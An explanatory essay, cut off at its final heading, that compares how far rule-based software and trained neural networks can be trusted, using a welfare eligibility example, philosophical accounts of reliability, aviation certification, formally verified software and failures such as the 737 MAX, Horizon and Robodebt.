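# Can trained neural networks be trusted as much as systems built from explicit rules?

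## How does a system built from rules differ from one that is trained?

A rule-based system follows instructions or if-then rules that people wrote; payroll software and tax calculators mostly work this way. A trained system is a neural network, a large mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit a body of data or score well on some measure. The language models behind ChatGPT and similar products are trained systems, as is most software that recognises faces or speech. Engineers have decades of practice judging rule-based systems, but they disagree about whether trained ones can be trusted as much. Much of that disagreement stems from how the two are built.

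### A benefit check written as rules

Suppose a welfare office pays a food allowance to poor households. With invented limits, a programmer could write the eligibility check like this:

1. If the household's monthly income is above $2,000, refuse.
2. If its savings are above $3,000 and no member is 60 or older, refuse.
3. If neither rule 1 nor rule 2 applies, approve.

Take a household with an income of $1,800, savings of $3,500 and a grandmother aged 67. The income is under the limit, so rule 1 does not apply. The savings are over the limit, but the grandmother's age keeps rule 2 from applying. That leaves rule 3, and the program returns "approve". Anyone who can read the rules can repeat the check on paper and get the same answer.

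In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers built much larger programs on this pattern and called them expert systems. An expert system stores if-then rules, usually drawn from specialists in some field. A separate component, the inference engine, finds the rules whose conditions match the facts of a case and applies them. Because the engine works rule by rule, it can also print the chain of rules that led to a conclusion.

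Real eligibility rules are longer and messier. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* covers two American programmes, the food benefit SNAP and the health insurance scheme Medicaid, whose rules are spread across long documents on federal and state websites. A policy team, a technology team or an outside vendor turns them into software, and one state official described updating the old code as "a scramble". Under Rules as Code, a government would publish an official machine-readable version of its rules, so that people could review the law, a plain-language outline of its logic and the code together. No US agency was publishing its eligibility code when the researchers wrote, so people who were refused benefits had no published code to check, however readable the rules in it were.

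### The same check learned from past decisions

Now suppose that nobody writes any rules, but the office has 50,000 old applications, each with the decision a caseworker made. A network can learn the task from these. Its inputs are three numbers per household: income in thousands of dollars, savings in thousands, and an age marker that is 1 if someone is 60 or older and 0 if not. The smallest possible network has a single unit, or "neuron". It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum *s* into a value between 0 and 1, which the office can treat as the probability of approval:

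*s* = *w*₁ × income + *w*₂ × savings + *w*₃ × age marker + *b*

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Suppose the weights start at −0.5, −0.5 and 0, with *b* at 2. For the grandmother's household, *s* is then −0.65 and the output is 0.34, which leans towards refusal. The caseworker approved this household, so the output should have been 1, and the error is 0.66. The training procedure, called gradient descent, adds to each weight the product of a small step size (here 0.1), the error and the input that the weight multiplies; *b* changes as if its input were 1. The three weights move to about −0.38, −0.27 and 0.07, *b* moves to 2.07, and the same household now gets 0.62. The procedure repeats this for one application after another, many times over, until the errors stop shrinking.

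If the trained network gives low scores to households with incomes above $2,000, it does so because the caseworkers refused such households, not because anyone entered that limit. If the caseworkers habitually refused people wrongly, the weights will tend to fit that pattern too.

One neuron cannot reproduce the three rules exactly, because a single sum lets a very low income offset large savings, which the rules do not allow. Practical networks therefore stack many neurons in layers, each working on the outputs of the one before. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper ones combine these into faces or objects. These features result from the same repeated adjustment of weights, rather than from developers' choices.

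The old files will not contain every kind of household. They may include none with almost no income and $40,000 in the bank. The written rules still determine the answer in that case, which is to refuse the household unless someone in it is 60 or older. The network also produces an answer, but it depends on how weights fitted to other households happen to extend to this one. Generalisation is how a trained system behaves on inputs that were not in its training data.

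### Language models

People resort to training a network when they cannot write rules that cover the task. Sifakis (2026) recalls in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that for decades machines could not reliably recognise a pedestrian on a crowded street or read a handwritten note, and that machine learning changed this. Similarly, nobody has managed to write if-then rules that define a good summary.

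Language models are trained in two steps. In the first, pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that might come next. The right answer is the word that does come next in the text, so the procedure can compute an error and adjust the weights, as in the benefit example. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares the weights to the knobs of a shower, with the error determining which way to turn each one and how far. Pre-training is much larger in scale, with developers running through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

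The resulting model predicts text but is not yet much of an assistant. In the second step, post-training, developers first train it further on selected examples. Its outputs are then given a score, called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise that score. The score may come from human preferences between answers or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Developers usually alternate between this training and tests until the results satisfy them.

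Training optimizes a network only for prediction and reward, but the network also develops many other abilities. Trott points out that a network trained only to predict words becomes sensitive to grammar, to whether an event is plausible, and even to what a character in a story knows. He imagines someone training a machine of cogs and levers to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes, then finding that it can also drive.

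### Finding the cause of a wrong output

If the programmer had left the words about age out of rule 2, the grandmother's household would be refused. Someone would trace the refusal to rule 2, and the programmer would add the missing words. They could also work out exactly which households the change affects: those with an older member, savings above $3,000 and an income within the limit.

If the trained network wrongly refuses the same household, there is no such line, because the output came from all the weights at once. Raising the weight on savings would make the network accept this household, but it would also shift the result for every other household that has savings.

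The cause of a trained model's behavior can sometimes be found. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one search in unusual detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. With a later model, staff noticed that two thirds of the uses came from the 2.5% of responses written in an optional "Nerdy" personality. They then compared training outputs for the same task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage a nerdy style had scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

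That reward applied only when the Nerdy setting was on, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. According to OpenAI, this happened because some of the rewarded outputs went back into the training data, and the models learned from them to mention goblins in other settings too. The company dropped the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it also mentioned goblins often, so OpenAI added a written instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit the mentions.

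OpenAI did find a quite specific cause, but it was a bias in a scoring scheme. Staff found it by counting words across many outputs, and the thorough fix could only help models whose training had not yet started.

### "Grown, not built"

Generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, crediting the phrase to Chris Olah, with whom he co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In his examples, a food delivery app lets him tip the driver because a person programmed it to, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it uses one word and not another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they take it as a sign that the field produced working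 systems but failed to discover how intelligence works, as it had set out to do.

The saying is right that people can make a thing without understanding it in detail, but it misleads when taken further. Trott objects that it leaves out exactly what is unknown. Engineers know the training goal and method, and they can read every weight and arithmetical step. They lack an account of why particular abilities appear and how the weights produce them. A network is also much easier to inspect than a plant, since its owner can copy it, change one number and run it again.

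The comparison also makes the developers sound more passive than they are. Amodei himself notes that people choose the architecture (the layout of neurons and connections), the broad type of data and the training algorithm. They also remove duplicates and harmful material from the data. The forum post *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* instead compares training to breeding dogs from wolves, because breeders decide what to select for. The post adds that training is more exact, since it adjusts every weight on every example, whereas a breeder must wait for a useful mutation.

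This seems closer to what developers do, though the post then claims that they have "complete control" over the reward. That is true in a narrow sense, because OpenAI chose its Nerdy reward freely. But by its own account, OpenAI did not know that the reward favored mentions of goblins.

### Cases in between

A decision tree is also learned from data, but it is simpler than a neural network and can be easy to read. Given the 50,000 old applications, the learning algorithm looks for the single question that best separates approvals from refusals, perhaps "is the income above $1,985?", and then repeats the search within each of the two groups. The resulting tree looks much like the programmer's three rules, although nobody wrote it, and an official who finds $1,985 a strange figure can change it to $2,000. A tree with thousands of branches is much harder to read.

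Written rules can also be hard to follow. The Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used an expert system called R1, later XCON, to configure its machines. Wright (1993) reports that it had as many as 6,000 rules by some estimates, and that the company reckoned 40 to 50% of the system's product knowledge changed every year. The most serious drawback was the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid. Each rule may be clear by itself, but when several match the same facts, the inference engine has to pick one to apply first, and applying it can change the facts that the others depend on. Someone could therefore read every rule and still be unable to predict what they would do together.

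Many products combine both kinds of system. In the terms of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ChatGPT is a system that combines several trained models with software for web access, content processing and the chat window. The instruction about goblins reads like a rule, but no inference engine applies it. The network processes it as more text, and how well the output conforms depends on the weights. Trained models can also be used to write explicit rules. In experiments published by Digital Government Hub, researchers had language models from 2024 draft eligibility code from SNAP and Medicaid policies, and concluded that people still had to supervise the work when the logic was complex. Whether a person or a model drafts such code, the result is a set of explicit rules that a reviewer can read line by line.

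### What there is to check against

To check either kind of system, engineers need a specification, which is a statement of what the system must and must not do that is precise enough to check against. An example is "Never refuse a household that is within both limits." Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated range. Sifakis lists it, along with testing, fault tolerance and known operating limits, among the methods that give people evidence for trusting traditional systems. He argues that AI systems change what it takes to show reliability, because their behaviour comes from the interaction of millions of parameters.

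The proof for the three rules takes one sentence: a household within both limits triggers neither rule 1 nor rule 2, so rule 3 approves it. A proof is also possible for the one-neuron network, if the office approves every score above 0.5. With the weights it had after its single adjustment, more income or savings always lowers the output and an older member raises it, so the lowest-scoring household within the limits has exactly $2,000 of income, $3,000 of savings and nobody aged 60. That household scores 0.62, so every household within the limits is approved. In a network with several layers, more income may raise the output for some households and lower it for others, so there is no obvious worst case to check.

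## What would justify trusting either kind of system?

When people say they trust a pocket calculator, they usually mean only that they expect it to give the right answer. Philosophers often call this reliance and reserve the word "trust" for a relation in which the other party takes on a responsibility and deserves blame for neglecting it. For example, a bus passenger relies on the brakes to work and trusts the driver to be sober. If the brakes fail, it makes no sense to resent them, but the passenger may well resent the company for skipping their inspection.

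In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that no one should trust AI in the fuller sense. She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises without being certain of them, and she argues that software is not a person's peer. Her more important point is that nobody should need to trust AI, because developers can record who wrote which code and why, which data they used and how they tested the result. People can then know how likely the system is to do its task, and can hold its makers liable for damage. As an example, she writes that after every fatal driverless car crash, the world has known within a week what the car perceived, how it interpreted its sensor readings and why it acted as it did.

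Bryson wants such standards for all software, with or without AI. But they are easier to meet with written rules, because a log can show which rule excluded a household, while a log of the trained network does not show the reason. Bryson also assumes that people can know how likely a trained system is to do its task, which critics of these systems dispute.

Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, reserves the word "trust" for agents who can take responsibility for their choices. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen instead treats trust as an attitude of not questioning, which a climber can take towards a rope. Neither a rule-based nor a trained system can take responsibility for anything, so the comparison between them is mostly about reliance. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry that covers both pre-programmed AI and machine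 learning, Beisbart (2026) asks what could justify people in basing beliefs on a system's outputs. Philosophers have given two main answers.

### Following how the output came about

One answer is that people must be able to follow how the system produced the output. A mathematician who has checked every step of a proof has grounds of this kind for believing the theorem. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called the lack of such grounds epistemic opacity. Under his definition, which Durán discusses in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all the elements of the process that matter for justifying its result.

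Opacity therefore depends on who is examining the system and when. An applicant who has never seen the code for the three-rule benefit check can't tell how it reaches a decision, though its programmer can.

Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which people program from known equations. No human can check every step of a large simulation. In 2004 he attributed this to the speed of the machines, since a person could in principle examine each step if the computation ran slowly enough. Scientists need that speed, so he concluded that they had to stop insisting on transparency. If the standard is that a person must be able to check every step in practice, a large rule-based program fails it, and so does a neural network.

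The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes between knowing the high-level rules a program follows, how the code carries them out, and what happened in a particular run. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, applies this distinction to simulations and deep learning (the training of networks with many layers). A simulation's users may be unable to check a particular run, but they know its equations and how the code solves them. Nobody can state the high-level rules of a trained network, if it has any, so slowing the network down would not help us understand it.

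Being able to follow a process does not by itself justify its results. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used about 1,850 photos, roughly 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. Given one photo from each group, the network scored the "criminal" one higher about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve, so the original result did not come from memorising alone.

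Suppose Wu and Zhang could show exactly how the network combined the curve of the mouth with the distance between the eyes. Durán argues that this would give nobody a reason to believe that a particular man is a criminal, since it would only describe the procedure whose soundness is in question. Likewise, anyone could follow a written rule such as "if the mouth curves by more than this much, output *criminal*", but that would not give them a reason to believe its output.

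However, understanding how a system reaches its results can give people good reasons to reject them. Durán also mentions an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Anyone who learns this will stop relying on it to identify a husky in the snow, however high its test score. People can find this kind of flaw in written rules by reading them, but with a trained network, someone first has to discover what the outputs depend on.

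### Being reliably right

The other answer, which philosophers call reliabilism, is that a process need only be reliable. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) borrows an example in which an expert bird-watcher and a novice both see a bird land on a branch and correctly believe that it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, but the expert's belief is justified because it comes from a process that usually gets birds right, even though the expert could not describe that process in any detail. Smart and colleagues think most people who use machine learning already reason this way, whether or not they know it.

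Durán's version, computational reliabilism, is meant for algorithms of all kinds. A person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one that gives true outputs most of the time. By this he means a tendency to be right over a suitable range of cases, rather than just a good record so far. Since nobody can observe a tendency directly, Durán looks for "reliability indicators", which he sorts into three types:

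- **Technical performance.** This includes error rates, tests on unfamiliar data, formal verification where it is possible, and the past success of the methods used. For a diagnostic program, developers might compare its forecasts with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease.
- **Scientific practice.** Here the question is whether the concepts and assumptions in the system fit what specialists know about the subject.
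- **Social scrutiny.** Other researchers try to replicate the results, argue about them, and accept or reject them.

The face classifier does well on the first type and fails on the second. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social circumstances, and Wu and Zhang did not connect their categories to any of these. A system may also be reliable in only one place. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best judgement.

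This account does not favour written rules as such, so a trained network with strong indicators deserves more reliance than a rule-based program with weak ones. Durán counts the Therac-25 as unreliable, for example, and it was a radiotherapy machine whose conventional software gave patients overdoses. In practice, proofs are easier to obtain for explicit rules, but a network that classifies images may have far more test results behind it than any set of rules for the same job.

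Humphreys himself raised an objection to judging systems by how often they are right. Some errors are too rare to change the overall rate but serious enough that people should stop relying on the system. Durán gives the example of software that had worked properly on the Ariane 4 rocket but led to the loss of the first Ariane 5. Durán answers that such errors occur when an indicator is missing, inadequate or incorrect, and that formal verification would have caught the Ariane error.

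That argument is persuasive for Ariane 5, where engineers could have named the missing check before the launch. It is less reassuring for a trained network, where it is much harder to say in advance which unusual input will cause trouble and what check would reveal it. Durán also admits that he has no settled way to weigh conflicting indicators, so two careful people could agree on all the evidence about a system and still disagree about whether to rely on it.

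### What doctors accept

Medicine offers perhaps the best precedent for relying on things nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, though its mechanism remains uncertain. Doctors have also made mistakes by trusting convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a large trial those who took it developed more cancer and died at a higher rate.

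If trials count for more than explanations with drugs, it is hard to see why the same should not hold for software. A hospital that chooses a readable set of rules over a more accurate network will misdiagnose some patients the network would have diagnosed correctly. Several authors have suggested that putting interpretability first in medical AI may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend this priority against that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

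A well-known case offers evidence for both sides. Researchers compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and a neural network was the most accurate. But models trained on the patients' records learned that those with asthma were at lower risk. That was true in the data because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used these predictions to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthmatics. The researchers preferred a less accurate model because they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

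One reply, which seems right, is that the network correctly predicted who dies given the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different question. This suggests approving models only for named uses, as regulators do with drugs. But somebody still has to notice that the two questions differ, and a readable model made that much easier here. Approval by use also works better for a model that reads retinal scans than for a chatbot, which people consult about almost anything.

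### Instruments and experts

People rely on thermometers and specialists every day without checking each result. Duede argues that the grounds for doing so do not carry over to deep learning.

Some instruments work through a physical process that happens whenever the conditions are right, whether or not the user understands it. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation frees an electron in a gas, and that electron frees others, producing a measurable charge. Galileo kept improving his telescopes before anyone could properly explain how lenses bend light. Aspirin is similar, since every tablet has the same chemistry. A trained network runs on physical chips, but whether its answers are right depends on the function it has learned, and no law of nature ties that function to the facts it is supposed to predict.

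Other instruments, such as simulations, work through theory. People can rely on them because they know which principles the instruments apply and under what conditions those principles hold. Benefit software, which Duede does not discuss, fits this description well because its principles are the regulations, and a reader can compare the code with them. An expert system built on specialists' rules of thumb fits less well, because its rules may rest on little except the specialists' experience. A trained network would also fit if interpretability research, which explains a network's behaviour from its internal computation, could recover general rules from the weights. In 2022 Duede saw no good reason to think that the weights contained such rules.

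Experts, unlike instruments, have reasons that others can examine. A physicist may accept a theorem on a respected mathematician's word, but only because someone has checked the proof. Duede argues that even if a network has something like reasons, nobody can inspect them. The explanation tools he considers estimate how the output would change if the input changed slightly, which is not how scientists assess a colleague's argument.

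Duede thinks the remaining option, test results, cannot justify trust on its own, since networks with equally good scores can behave differently in use. He still believes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but on new grounds that philosophers have yet to work out. He expects these grounds to come from experiments on the networks themselves.

Beisbart's leading example makes that look a little too strict. AlphaFold 2, a network from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and comparisons with experimental data show that a high fraction of its predictions are highly accurate. Given this record, Beisbart finds it fair to say that people are justified in believing the next prediction, or at least in taking it as an excellent approximation. It helps that AlphaFold 2 predicts only one kind of thing and that laboratories can check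 its predictions. Users still have to trust, in the full sense of the word, the researchers who measured the accuracy. A chatbot has no comparable record to justify believing its next answer, because the questions people ask it don't belong to a single task.

Duede accepts that a system's opacity is harmless when people can verify its output independently. AlphaGeometry, another of Beisbart's examples, proves theorems in Euclidean geometry, and a reader can check its proofs without knowing anything about the system.

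### Decisions about people

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing an output, but not acting on one when the decision may keep someone in prison or deny them a loan. They argue that such decisions also need a moral justification, so the person affected must be able to challenge the decision and somebody must answer for it. Their main example is COMPAS, an American tool that scores how likely prisoners are to offend again. Such scores may accurately predict the rate of re-arrest among 10,000 prisoners, but they do not explain why a particular prisoner would be re-arrested, and he cannot present extenuating circumstances to the model. They propose surrounding such systems with a moral "wrapper" of human procedures through which people can contest the results.

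Rule-based systems also need safeguards around them, such as a right of appeal. The benefit program has no exception for a family whose savings are set aside for a funeral, so it will refuse them every time. Written rules do give applicants more grounds for appeal. An applicant excluded by rule 2 can show that the office recorded the savings wrongly, or that the programmer left out an exception in the law. An applicant refused by the network can dispute the recorded numbers but cannot point to a mistaken step. Applicants lose the advantage of written rules if the office keeps its code secret.

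### Human minds are opaque too

All these doubts about trained networks seem to apply to people too. Doctors learn their judgement from thousands of cases, nobody can read their brains, and they may come up with the reasons for a decision after making it. Bryson calls human brains far more inscrutable than anything people have built. Yet societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why.

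Sifakis replies that people trust each other for reasons that do not extend to machines. They expect other people to know the common rules and to have something to lose by breaking them, such as reputation, income or freedom. A machine has nothing like this to lose. He therefore wants the developers and organisations behind a system to be responsible for it.

The argument from punishment does not by itself distinguish trained systems from rule-based ones, because neither can be punished. It also does not rule out relying on an opaque system whose makers are liable. A hospital can be held responsible for a drug that nobody can explain, and it could be held responsible for a network in the same way. Liability gives makers a motive to be careful, but it does not give them the knowledge they need to take effective precautions.

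Sifakis also argues that tests for people rely on shared understanding. A driving test lasts less than an hour and covers few of the situations a driver will meet. It is enough for people because the examiner can assume that the candidate has a working picture of the world, understands what other drivers are trying to do, and can make a moral judgement when something unforeseen happens. In his view, an AI system that passes the same test has shown only that its outputs match a competent driver's under those conditions. He would say the same of a system that passes a medical examination.

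A rule-based driving program would also lack the human background, but its engineers could at least read its rules to see what it will do when a traffic light fails. With a trained network, they can rely on neither a shared background nor readable rules. Language models complicate this somewhat, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can describe human norms in detail. Sifakis answers that a system may represent a norm and still not act on it.

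## How far can systems built from explicit rules be trusted?

The best evidence for trusting software made of explicit rules comes from airliners. Computers help to fly almost all modern airliners, and regulators generally expect the software's developers to follow a standard called DO-178. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under that standard.

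### Certifying airborne software

The current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could do, from level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D, the lowest level that has any.

Much of the work consists of tracing code back to requirements. Engineers start from what the aircraft system must do, derive requirements for the software, and refine these until a programmer can write code from them. They record which requirement each piece of code carries out and which tests check it. An inspector can then find out why any part of the program is there, and developers must remove or justify code that serves no requirement.

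The tests come from the requirements too. After running them, developers measure coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

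Take the benefit check from earlier, written as a single decision. It refuses a household if its income is above $2,000, or if its savings are above $3,000 and nobody in it is 60 or older. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Household | Income above $2,000? | Savings above $3,000? | Nobody 60 or older? | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | refuse |
| 2 | no | no | yes | approve |
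| 3 | no | yes | no | approve |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | refuse |

Households 1 and 2 differ only in savings, 1 and 3 only in age, and 3 and 4 only in income, and the decision differs within each pair. Households 1 and 2 alone would satisfy level B, because the program refuses one and approves the other. But a faulty program that treated everyone as under 60 would pass both tests and fail only on household 3.

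Testing every combination of *n* conditions takes 2ⁿ tests, while MC/DC can take as few as *n* + 1, according to the testing-tool vendor LDRA. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes an industry survey in which many developers still found the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

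MC/DC cannot reveal a condition that is missing from the code. If the programmer had forgotten about age, the decision would contain only two conditions, and three tests would cover it fully. A test written from the requirements would catch the omission if the requirements include age.

Levy and Perl note that a critical function such as flight control must fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years of continuous operation. This target applies to the whole aircraft system, including its backups, and the DO-178 software standard does not assign a failure rate to software. The target therefore does not prove, as they claim, that engineers can verify numerical safety limits for very complex systems. DO-178 relies on the idea that disciplined work leaves few dangerous errors. The safety record fits that idea, though pilots and backup systems are partly responsible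 for it.

### Programs with proofs

Some programs come with stronger evidence than tests. The kernel of an operating system has full control of the hardware, so one error in it can defeat every other protection on the machine. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia formally verified seL4, a small kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. They specified what each kernel operation must do and proved that, for any input, the C code does only what the specification allows. The proof checker Isabelle confirmed every step.

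While comparing the design with the C code, the team found 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automatic code analysis had found only 16 of them. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the time spent building tools for it.

To verify the C code, Klein's team assumed that the hardware worked as described, that a few hundred lines of assembly code were right, and that the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions) made no mistakes. Researchers later removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by checking the machine code itself. The assumption about hardware is harder to remove. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that let programs steal data by measuring how long operations take, and the seL4 proofs do not cover timing.

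Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France built CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program prescribes. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, which they translated with several compilers and ran. If the same program gave different answers, at least one compiler had translated it incorrectly.

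Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. The mistakes they found in CompCert were in places the proof did not cover, such as the unverified code that first reads the program. In one case, Leroy's description of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, testing with Csmith had found no program that the development version of CompCert translated wrongly. CompCert was the only compiler in the study with that result.

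This is about as good as the evidence for software gets, and researchers have since proved properties of some small neural networks too. But CompCert's developers could state exactly what a correct translation is. A proof will not help when the specification is hard to write or contains a mistake.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high, so it added a function called MCAS to the flight control software. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly while the reading stayed high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

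MCAS did what Boeing's requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and counter it within seconds. In their 2019 report on the first crash, Indonesian investigators listed that assumption and the reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors. Complete traces and MC/DC tests would only have confirmed that the code matched the requirements.

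Whether Levy and Perl's statement about crashes is true therefore depends on what counts as a software failure. It is true of MCAS if failure means that code departs from its requirements. That definition is narrow, since most passengers would say that software has failed if it repeatedly forces the plane's nose down.

Even in the narrow sense, the record is not perfect, because an error in certified software played some part in the crash. Boeing's requirements included a standard warning for when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed, but the display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and left the correction for a later update. The Indonesian investigators counted the missing warning as another contributing factor because the warning could have helped mechanics find the bad sensor after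 the aircraft's previous flight, but they did not say it would have prevented the crash.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches. The sub-postmasters who ran most branches had to cover any shortfall it showed. But the code itself had errors. In 2015, for example, someone at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record £8,000 in cash, and the screen froze. Each further press of the key entered the sum again, so Horizon recorded £32,000 and the branch appeared to be missing £24,000.

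The Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute people for theft and false accounting. According to the BBC, more than 900 sub-postmasters were wrongly accused. The official Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, in its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), calls the ordeal "disastrous" and records that some people went to prison and some died before receiving compensation. The Post Office reports in *We apologise unreservedly* that it has paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people.

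Horizon was a set of written instructions, and Fujitsu's engineers found errors in it. *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1* (Jones, 2025) quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version could make mistakes. The people on trial could not read the code or the error logs. According to Computer Weekly, a High Court judge criticised this in 2019 because sub-postmasters had to say what was wrong with a system that only their opponents could examine.

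### Presuming that the computer is right

The law in England and Wales made this worse. From 1984, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act barred computer records as evidence unless somebody showed that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. Without access to the system, few defendants can show that the software may have been faulty. If one does, the other side must prove that it was working.

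The government asked for evidence on the presumption until April 2025 and promised to publish a summary of the responses. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti asked the House of Lords to abolish the presumption. Under her proposal, a court would have to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable if someone had reasonable grounds to challenge it. She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, says he understood that the minister meant to act through court rules instead. Citing the minister's own letter, he adds that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. He points out that courts in these countries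 continue to function.

The plan for England and Wales has turned out to be modest. According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. They approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with members of the Lords. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes these as rules to encourage compliance with conditions already in statute, so they would leave the presumption in place. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, does not include the changes. Most of those rules took effect on 5 October, and none of them amends the part on hearsay, where the changes would go.

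The committee's concern is reasonable, because ordinary prosecutions now involve enormous amounts of digital material. The government has suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts, fraud alerts and AI output, and leaving out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The present rule covers computers in general, so it seems to presume that a trained network is as reliable as an accounting program. Baroness Kidron told the Lords, in the debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, that the presumption that computers are reliable is untrue in an age of AI hallucinations and deepfakes, and that it creates distrust in the law.

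### Robodebt

In Australia, officials automated an unlawful rule. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight. Under a scheme that began in 2015 and became known as Robodebt, the government took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person could not explain the difference, the government demanded money back.

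Suppose a student had no job and drew benefits for half the year, then stopped claiming and earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. The calculation spread her A$26,000 income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. It therefore counted A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight when she had truthfully reported none, and produced a debt she did not owe.

In 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected around A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2023, a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel".

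The averaging rule was simple enough for anyone to check, and several people did. The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that such a scheme would not comply with the law. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not by itself establish a debt. The government did not appeal against his decision, but it continued the scheme until late 2019. Proving that the software calculated averages correctly would not have solved the legal problem.

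### Why expert systems stalled

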